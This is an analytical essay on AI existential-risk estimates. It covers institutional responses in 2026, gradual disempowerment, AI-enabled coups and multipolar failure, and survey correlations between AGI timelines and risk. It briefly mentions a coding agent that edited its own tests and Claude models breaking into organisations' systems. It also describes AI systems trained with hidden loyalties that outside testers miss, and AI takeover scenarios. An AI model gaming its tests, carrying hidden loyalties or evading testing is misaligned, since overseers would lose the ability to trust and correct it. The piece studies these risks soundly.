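His numbers are useful for judging how much an institutional response can lower someone's estimate. He isn't a clear example of the position, though, because he calls himself more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, and he thinks a good pause is less likely than not.

He expects more from companies than from treaties. He thinks the first AIs able to eliminate humanity would have a 50% chance of wanting to if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. Given the work companies actually do, he puts that chance at 20%. By his figures, the extra effort lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, while the chance of a pause lowers it by two or three.

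His 20% also leaves out a good deal that could go wrong with institutions. If AI does not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its future, such as a dictatorship, a nuclear war or partly misaligned AI. Adding that to the 20% gives 44%:

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

### What institutions did in 2026

If alignment is hard, a sufficient response has to keep companies from building AI that nobody can control, in every country that could build it, until researchers have solved alignment. By that standard the response in 2026 was weak, although governments and companies moved faster than a cynic might have expected.

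The most forceful step may have come in June. According to the investor Michael Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. If so, the government can interrupt a leading company's business at short notice. But taking a model off the market does not stop the company from training the next one, and Alexander's worst case begins inside a laboratory.

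Parekh reports that in September, within a day of Amodei's call to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him in public. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had already argued against slowing down, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by six American companies. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

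The original commitments had no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced some deadlines, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

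This is some evidence for Pichai's view. An administration that Alexander considers temperamentally opposed to a pause obtained safety promises from the leading companies about three weeks after the public alarm began, and added dates nine weeks later. But the accord doesn't bind anyone in China or require anyone to stop training. The auditors will also face the same difficulty as METR's reviewers, because if alignment is hard, nobody yet has a test that can certify a very capable model as safe.

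#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
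- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The item about AI doing what people want is essentially the alignment problem. Governments can agree that it is important, but they can't solve it by signing a document. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's own AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If that is right, a compact strong enough for hard alignment would have to specify what happens when a developer can't show that its system is controllable, which the four published aims don't do.

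The proposal does show that a head of government can take loss of control seriously because of a briefing, without waiting for a catastrophe. But it may delay action at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

#### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Alexander thinks almost any Democrat would be more willing to negotiate a pause than the Trump administration, so the result should make a pause slightly more likely. But the president, not Congress, negotiates with China, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

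Someone who expects AGI late has more reason to hope for a better government by the time it arrives. Alexander's median date for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, is 2034, and Americans will elect a president twice before then. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo expect, the current administration will still be in office.

#### How much time the slowdowns buy

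Anthropic's six-week training delay is the clearest case of a company giving something up. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. Gould and Bostock tested this proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They found that the wait would delay superintelligence by months rather than years, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

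| Measure | Estimated time gained |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| Well-designed US–China pause | 20 to 50 years (Astral Codex Ten) |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because they refer to different milestones, and the figures for the waits and the training delay are only as reliable as the models behind them. Still, even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei thinks a "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Only the US–China pause would provide the many years Lifland considers necessary.

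None of this refutes Pichai. He expects people to rally when the risk is high, and METR judged that the models of 2026 were still too limited to pose much risk of catastrophe, so his argument predicts only a modest response so far. If alignment is hard, his optimism depends on governments moving from voluntary audits to something like the inspections MIRI proposes before AI reaches the point of no return.

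## How can someone think alignment is solvable and still expect disaster?

AI can do exactly what its operators want and still cause a catastrophe. The operators may want something terrible, or their separate choices may add up to a result that none of them wanted. For example, engineers could fix a coding agent that used to edit its own tests, and someone planning a coup could then use it to write reliable software.

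Bengio comes close to this position, since he now thinks a deliberate seizure of power is more likely than an accidental loss of control. The researchers who developed the main arguments that solving alignment would not be enough are less confident about alignment. Jan Kulveit, in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), calls the risk of a rapid loss of control "real and unacceptably high". Tom Davidson, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), ranks coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover. Anyone who accepts their arguments and also expects researchers to solve alignment holds the mixed position.

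### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and his co-authors introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the idea, contrasts it with older accounts in which AI systems suddenly seize control. Kulveit's starting point is that the economy, the state and culture serve people largely because they need people. If AI can replace human minds in all three, that reason disappears:

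1. Companies replace employees with AI because it is cheaper and better. People lose their wages, and their strikes no longer hurt anyone.
2. Governments raise their money from AI companies instead of workers, so they have less reason to educate citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them.
3. Ideas used to spread only if human minds took them up. Once AI systems write and pass on much of the culture, ideas that are bad for people can thrive. Governments can also use AI to shape opinion, which makes resistance harder to organise.

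One of Kulveit's readers argued that a government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, roads and perhaps hospitals, while one that lives off gold deposits near a port does not. AI could put every government in the second position, even if every AI system did its job faithfully.

People need a lot of land, food and energy, and institutions that no longer depend on people could put these to other uses. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could lead to extinction or something similarly bad. The process may not be slow, even though it is called "gradual". One reader thought it could take from a few months to several years.

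This argument contradicts the reassuring package's premise that slow change gives people many chances to step in. If Kulveit is right, people would have less power to correct course with each decade.

People often tell Kulveit that some other institution will make up for the loss. If he brings up wages, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he asks why the state would do that, they point to culture and democracy. If he doubts those, they return to economics or government. He calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the same change weakens all three institutions at once.

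Modern states support many people who neither work nor pay tax, which is some evidence against his argument. One explanation is that people with influence care about relatives who have none. That protection might not last if nearly everyone lost their influence at the same time.

#### Would aligned AI warn us?

Because the process is slow, people might also be able to stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they will come to understand this danger much better as it unfolds, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may become apparent only when it is too late to respond. They could also get help from powerful AI, which, if aligned, could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise.

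Kulveit replies that the AI probably won't be yours, because powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems. By then, weaker AI will already have changed those organisations' incentives. An AI aligned to a ministry might truthfully tell a citizen that only drastic reform would preserve people's influence, then refuse to help with that reform because the ministry forbids it. Kulveit allows that better thinking may be able to solve this problem too.

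His reply gives a reason why ordinary people might not get such help, but doesn't show that they won't. Voters and workers have plenty of influence today, and could use it to secure AI that represents them. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is most doubtful in the early stages, when many people are losing their jobs but the economy still needs the remaining workers. One critic thinks AI representatives would mostly solve the problem and doubts that all of humanity would lose power, but finds it quite plausible that a much smaller group would end up with most of it.

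### Seizing power with obedient AI

A small group could also take power deliberately. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, wrote a paper on this with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and discussed it with Daniel Filan in the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Even dictators need help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries and workers have to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. They think it could remove this check in several ways:

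- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone.
- Someone trains AI to serve them secretly while it appears to serve everyone, and the AI builds the same loyalty into later models.
- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, or to hack the robots and drones that an army already has.

They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The plotters would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

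In the paper's illustrative story, the US government puts all advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves, in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI that answers only to him. At his AI adviser's suggestion, he orders that every later system have a hidden loyalty to him. Outside testers miss the loyalty because his project is far ahead of everyone else's. The army then deploys these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

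Those robots did exactly what Reeves, who was in charge of developing their AI, intended, although the generals might call them misaligned for ignoring orders. His story contradicts the idea that AI is safe as long as people control it, because the outcome depends on which people control it. Honest warnings from the AI would not help either, because they would go to Reeves.

#### Could the AI refuse?

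Developers already train AI to refuse to help build bombs, and could train it to refuse to help with coups. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader proposed that companies never build a version that obeys every order. Someone replied that this was plausible, because a model can be very useful inside a company without being completely obedient.

Such training would make a coup harder, but the plotter may be the person in charge of it. Another reader feared that if developers gave AI fixed values that turned out to be terrible, nobody could change them. Developers can correct an AI's mistakes only if it accepts new instructions, and a plotter can exploit that.

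#### Would a coup be the lesser evil?

One commenter accepted that coups could happen but questioned whether preventing them would make the world safer. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future, while a human takeover destroys 10% of it but rules out an AI takeover. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then prefer a human takeover.

The reply was that a successful coup is evidence that alignment was going well, because the plotter had to trust AI with enough power to seize a country, and the AI handed the power back. An AI takeover was probably already unlikely in that future, so without the coup there would most likely have been no takeover at all. The commenter wasn't fully convinced, because a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as it found one useful.

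Davidson also doubts the 10% figure, and has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI takeover. Many precautions guard against both, such as checking models for hidden loyalties and monitoring what they do. He adds that the danger of coups might persuade people to slow AI development even if they never see strong evidence of misalignment.

### Competition between aligned systems

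In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, described a catastrophe that nobody plans. "Multipolar" means that several AI-enabled powers coexist and none is in charge of the others.

In Critch's story, companies buy software that automates management. The most automated companies make deals fastest, and the others have to copy them or fall behind. Automated mines, builders and factories trade more and more with each other, until together they can operate without anyone else. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so they struggle to show in court that the companies have harmed them. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve people, nobody can stop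 them from slowly using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, or with banks automating instead of dropping out. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing in that direction. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, fixing one company's AI might change very little.

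Critch rejects the assumption, common among people who focus on technical alignment, that the world will be safe if every developer can make its own AI safe. Several readers thought his argument still relied on misalignment, and asked why a company's AI would let its shareholders run out of water if it really served them.

Critch answered that each board would tell its AI to stop consulting it because consultation slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none could negotiate an end to it. One critic replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "alignment", which Critch treats as a matter of degree and thinks competition would reduce over time.

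The objection that honest AIs would warn people is stronger against disasters caused by competition than against coups. A few governments control most of the world's military and economic power, and they already regulate companies over matters far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that competition was about to kill them and their families, and only a handful of leaders would need to agree to stop it.

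Looking after people might also cost very little. Suppose nearly every owner reinvests 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the other 5% on people. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then after the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner still has about 69% of their original share of total wealth. Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny, but thought that those who ignored human values could quickly gain a lead early on, before anyone had reached an agreement.

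#### Critch's estimates

In 2021 Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would compete away their control of AI until humanity died out this century. He gave a takeover by a single AI power at most about 3%. By October 2024 he was far more pessimistic. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gives an 80% chance of AGI before the end of 2029 and an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the transition:

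- 35%: people lose control of one of the first AGIs, and this leads to extinction.
- 50%: people avoid that, but gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or war.
- 15%: humanity survives.

He expects most of the second danger to arise in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. In the discussion *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he confirmed that the 35% and the 50% do not overlap. On his figures, humanity will probably avoid extinction from losing control of the first AGIs but die out later from the second danger.

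Critch's main new reason was what he calls "successionism", the acceptance of machines replacing humanity within our lifetimes. Some people might accept this out of selfishness or hatred of humanity, and others because they see AI as humanity's children. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Obedient AI would obey these developers too, and he expects them to grow more powerful as industries that serve machines, such as mining and construction, outgrow those that serve people, such as healthcare and farming.

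This partly answers the point about warnings, because a warning won't stop someone who doesn't mind the outcome. But a reader of the essay noted that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's power. They mainly need to agree that the danger is real and on which policies would prevent it, and AI could help with both. If humanity has AGI for years before extinction, they would also have time to use that help. Critch's successionists would have to outgrow everyone else before governments acted, which seems possible but hardly the default outcome. His 50% estimate is a personal judgement, and his argument supports a serious risk much better than it supports such a high number.

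### How much would solving alignment reduce the risk?

The three-factor formula counts only disasters from misaligned AI, so it needs another term. Let D be the chance of such a disaster if powerful AI arrives, which is the misalignment factor multiplied by the failure factor. Let H be the chance that a catastrophe happens anyway if that disaster does not, through any of the routes above. Then:

overall risk = P(powerful AI by a date) × [D + (1 − D) × H]

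Alexander's 44% total, which includes dictatorship and other permanent setbacks, has the same structure. For Critch, we can assume AGI is certain by 2050 and set D to his 35%. His other 50% must come from the remaining 65% of futures, so H is 50/65, or about 77%.

- Alignment unsolved: 35% + 65% × 77% ≈ 85%
- Alignment solved: 0% + 100% × 77% = 77%

Solving alignment removes a 35% danger but lowers the total risk by only 8 percentage points, because the second danger would still lead to disaster in most of the futures it saves. In general, the reduction is D × (1 − H), the chance of the first disaster times the chance of avoiding the second. Removing the second danger instead would lower the total risk to 35%. This fits Critch's decision to found a healthcare company, which he hopes will help keep the economy serving people, although he still spends a day or more each week on the problem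 of controlling AI.

The calculation assumes that solving alignment leaves H unchanged, and the dispute over warnings is about whether it would. If honest AI advisers cut H from 77% to 40%, solving alignment would lower the total to 40%, a reduction of far more than 8 points. If perfectly obedient AI instead made coups so easy that H rose above 85%, solving alignment would increase the danger to humanity.

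## How common are mixed positions among people who give numbers?

Mixed positions seem to be common among people who publish probabilities, though most are mild. Nobody has counted them properly, because few people give separate figures for when AI will arrive, how hard it is to align and how well people will respond. The most detailed figures come from the reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, who gave probabilities for the steps of his argument between 2021 and 2023. Larger surveys collect less detail from each person.

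### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asked about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what they could gain by holding power over people. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each of his six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them refer to the period up to 2070:

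1. *Timelines*: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives*: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. *Alignment difficulty*: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. *High-impact failures*: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
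5. *Disempowerment*: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe*: this loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Premise 1 corresponds to arrival in the three-factor formula, and premise 3 corresponds roughly to misalignment. Premises 4 and 5 cover much of the failure factor, because they depend on whether people catch the problem in time.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the draft. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the comments of twelve who agreed to publish them, two of them anonymously. Ten of the twelve gave usable figures for both timelines and alignment difficulty, and Carlsmith's own figures make eleven:

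| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Overall risk | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% | 20% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
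| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% | 14% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% | 84% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% | 2% |

The last column, the risk if APS systems become feasible by 2070, is the overall risk divided by the timelines figure:

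- Wallace: 2% ÷ 10% = 20%
- Nanda: 9% ÷ 65% ≈ 14%
- Carlsmith: 5% ÷ 65% ≈ 8%
- Kokotajlo: 65% ÷ 77% ≈ 84%

Wallace's overall risk is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his conditional risk is more than twice as high.

These quotients are rough because the reviewers did not always get their overall figure by multiplying their other answers. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, which would make his conditional risk 57%, but he distrusted the multi-stage method and gave 65% overall. The 2070 deadline also makes late arrival look safer than it may be. If APS systems became feasible in 2065, only a catastrophe within the next five years would count.

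### Two people at 2%

Wallace and Anonymous 1, who both put the overall risk at 2%, are the closest match in the table to Ben and Anna. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but would be fairly dangerous if they were developed. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, thought they were very likely but put the risk at about one in 45 if they were developed.

Wallace, a philosopher, suspected that people will need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system. That would be a reason to expect such systems to arrive later and be easier to align, and his 30% for alignment difficulty is among the lower figures in the table. His alarm comes from the next two premises. He thought that if alignment turns out to be hard, trillion-dollar failures are almost certain and permanent disempowerment is likely to follow. His 20% is still far below what Byrnes or Benson-Tilsen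 would give, so he is a moderate example of "late but dangerous".

Anonymous 1, an engineer, gave the highest figure in the table for alignment difficulty, 80%, and the lowest for high-impact failures, 10%. The engineer expected warning shots and corrections to stop most problems from growing that large. This is close to the view that alignment is hard but institutions will cope, although the engineer relied on ordinary feedback rather than a treaty. The engineer's optimism depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 65% would raise the overall risk estimate from 2% to about 15%.

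David Thorstad, also a philosopher, is the most extreme case. He gave APS systems a 75% chance by 2070, nearly the same as Kokotajlo, but put the overall risk at one in five million. The low total reflects his 0.1% for alignment difficulty, but also his 20% for strong incentives to build such systems and 0.5% for permanent disempowerment. Even with Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his other answers would have put the overall risk below 0.01%.

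Thorstad's review asked for a better argument for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as power, and he has not found one since. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that none of its leading defences establishes one. His objection doesn't depend on when capable AI arrives, so he can expect capable AI without expecting it to take over. He also doesn't run an AI company, so he is a useful example of someone who is calm about fairly capable AI without having a stake in building it. But the reviews began almost half a century before 2070, so a high timelines figure here doesn't mean that someone expected AI soon in Amodei's sense.

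### Did the reviewers' answers go together?

Across the eleven people in the table, the correlation between the timelines and alignment-difficulty columns is about 0.50. Those who thought APS systems more likely by 2070 also tended to think them harder to align. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers calculated this figure, which comes from the two columns. It deserves little weight, since leaving out Thorstad raises it to about 0.84.

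By the off-pattern formula, a third of people would give mixed answers to two questions if the correlation were 0.50, and less than a fifth would if it were 0.84. Whether mixed answers look common or unusual therefore depends mostly on one philosopher. Open Philanthropy picked the eleven people by hand, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to above 0.8.

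The two columns also leave out some of the mixing. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both fit the pattern in those columns, since Wallace combines a low timelines figure with fairly easy alignment and Anonymous 1 combines a high one with hard alignment. They count as mixed only because of what they expected to happen afterwards. If we compare timelines with conditional risk instead, the correlation falls to about 0.2, and to roughly zero without Kokotajlo. Some of that drop is an artefact, because conditional risk is calculated by dividing by the timelines figure, so anyone who overstates that figure automatically understates conditional risk.

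These calculations exclude two reviewers. An anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for alignment difficulty. Nate Soares of MIRI gave 95%, but for a slightly different question about it, and put the overall risk above 77%. Including his 95% would raise the 0.50 to about 0.57. Soares's views fit the alarmed package almost completely, but part of his reasoning resembles the "solvable but still disastrous" view. He expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it were not all that hard.

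#### The superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Twenty of them gave figures for both timelines and alignment difficulty, and the correlation between the two was only about 0.09. With so few people, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5, so the superforecasters may not really differ from the first reviewers. One superforecaster was certain that alignment would be difficult but gave high-impact failures a chance of one in 100,000.

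After discussing the questions as a team, the superforecasters settled on these medians in May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 1% |

They were more alarmed than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less alarmed about the last three. As a group, they held a mixed position: they thought dangerous systems were likely and hard to align, but expected the damage to stay limited. Someone who saw only the 1% figure would think they were optimistic on every point.

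Each median may come from a different person, so perhaps no forecaster held this exact combination. The gap on the last premise may also be more about ethics than forecasting, because the forecasters had to judge whether it would be an existential catastrophe if AI took power from nearly everyone. Carlsmith moved towards their numbers, but not far, partly because he didn't find their written arguments very persuasive.

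### Safety leaders in 2026

In a more recent survey, from February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk questioned attendees before the event. The attendees were people who work on AI risk, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the median date for AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it.

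Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, which is the standard pattern, but the correlation between expected AGI year and risk estimate was weak (−0.25). The expected year accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared).

Nearly all of these people expected AGI well before 2100, so their overall and conditional risk estimates should be almost the same. This makes the comparison clearer than it was for Carlsmith's reviewers, some of whom gave low totals mainly because they doubted that the systems would arrive in time.

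With a correlation of this size, the off-pattern formula gives about 42%. In a group of 100 people, that would look like this:

| | Risk above the median | Risk below the median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI sooner than the median | 29 | 21 |
| AGI later than the median | 21 | 29 |

This is an illustration, not a count of the actual answers. Many of those were probably round numbers at or near the median. If the 59 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to a half because of sampling error alone.

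In this group, someone who expected AGI in 2034 and put the risk at 30% would count as "late but dangerous", although most of the public would find both figures alarming. No respondent gave a median date after 2045 or a risk below 5%. Nobody in the survey held views close to Narayanan's, and leaving out the calmest people can easily make the correlation weaker than it is in the wider population.

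Differences in wording probably made positions look more mixed than they were. Some respondents said their AGI dates would have been earlier if the definition had left out physical work, one of them by one to three years. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today had disappeared. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Random differences like these pull a correlation towards zero.

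#### Who might take over?

The survey also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into various dangers. Respondents agreed most strongly about takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more work on this. They leaned slightly towards less work on takeovers by misaligned AI. Almost all of that lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

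Respondents were judging where extra effort would do the most good, not which danger was larger, so their answers don't necessarily support the view that disaster could follow even if researchers solve alignment. Someone can think misaligned AI is the greater threat and still want the next researcher to study coups, because so few people study them. One respondent explicitly based their answer on how neglected the work was. In their essays for the event, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going.

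Critics objected that the invitees were too alike in outlook. One guessed that they represented about 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and complained that before the poll the organisers had given them memos, which were widely read, arguing for more work on human takeover. Another said that the sharpest dissenters from several other groups should have been there, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine-learning researchers. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but thought that many people had answered before reading the memos. The 73% is therefore good evidence of a priority within one influential circle, but much weaker evidence of what AI safety researchers think in general.

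### Field's two clusters

Field surveyed a very different group and found that certain views tended to go together, whereas the summit's figures showed little connection between them. The 111 respondents, about one in ten of the 1,090 people who received the survey, were mostly academics. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Few respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. All nine published averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

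Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field then drew a network in which a line joins two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. Two clusters appeared:

- *AI as a controllable tool*: AIs are tools that people can switch off, and the risks are overstated.
- *AI as an uncontrollable agent*: advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

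People with the first outlook also preferred shorter timelines, but Field asked when developers *should* build AGI, not when they will. A person can want AGI as soon as possible and still expect to wait until 2060. The statement closest to a forecast, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a view about timing with a view about whether to worry. Ben would reject it because he worries about AGI even though he expects it late. Field's clusters are therefore evidence that views about control go together, but they provide little evidence about whether expected dates go with those views.

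Respondents familiar with safety research were more likely to hold the second outlook. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It could also be that people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it. Field had each respondent read one of a set of short articles, three of which warned about advanced technology. The articles changed opinions only slightly, so unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation.

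### How clusters and exceptions can both exist

The weakest correlation drawn as a line in Field's network was 0.25, the same size as the one the summit's organisers called weak. It is reasonable both to draw the line and to call the correlation weak. With 111 respondents, a correlation this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two beliefs were unrelated, so the link is probably real. But it is also weak, since the off-pattern formula implies that about 42% of people would still give mixed answers.

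Field's network also groups statements rather than people, so the statements can form two clear clusters even if many respondents hold some beliefs from each. Similarly, arm length and leg length are strongly correlated, but people don't divide into a long-limbed group and a short-limbed group. Most are somewhere in the middle, and some have long arms and short legs.

Field's percentages suggest that at least a fifth of respondents took one belief from each cluster, agreeing both that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77%). These beliefs are compatible, since a researcher might think newspapers exaggerate the danger and still want colleagues to work on it.

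Safety researchers and academics also disagreed much more on some questions than on others. On Field's five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on whether people can always switch AI off, while academics averaged 2.93. On whether self-preservation drives will emerge, the averages were 3.71 and 3.35. Many academics apparently expected AI to develop these drives without concluding that it would be impossible to stop.

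A far larger survey found a similar mix of views without asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, though that doesn't mean they expected it soon. Asked what worried them most about AI, 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. The group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people who held these two views may mostly be different, since 95% of the group named some other worry.

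O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for the probability of a catastrophe, because they think a single number hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They cite an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Scientists in that group don't fit easily into either standard package, but without knowing what dates and probabilities they would give, we can't tell how many share Anna's view and how many share Ben's.

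## When people change their minds about timelines, do their risk estimates follow?

Surveys compare people who differ in much more than when they expect AGI. Two respondents, Anna and Ben, may also have different jobs, friends and temperaments, and any of these could explain why one of them worries more. Most of these traits and circumstances stay the same when Anna reads some news and moves her AGI date ten years earlier. If her estimate of the danger then rises too, this is better evidence that the two beliefs are connected than any comparison between her and Ben.

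It is still imperfect evidence, because one piece of news can change both beliefs for separate reasons. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, a reader could conclude that AI was more capable and worse behaved than they had thought. Their timeline would shorten and their risk estimate would rise, even if they thought the speed of AI progress had no effect on risk.

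News that is only about speed is a cleaner test of whether risk estimates follow timelines. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before comes close to being such news, and Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people revised their timelines in response. He thinks they should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration themselves. People who are slow to revise their timelines may be even slower to revise their risk estimates, so a link could exist without showing up immediately.

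Arithmetic can also create the appearance of a link. Suppose someone raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 50% to 90%, and thinks throughout that AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe:

- Before: 50% × 20% = 10%
- After: 90% × 20% = 18%

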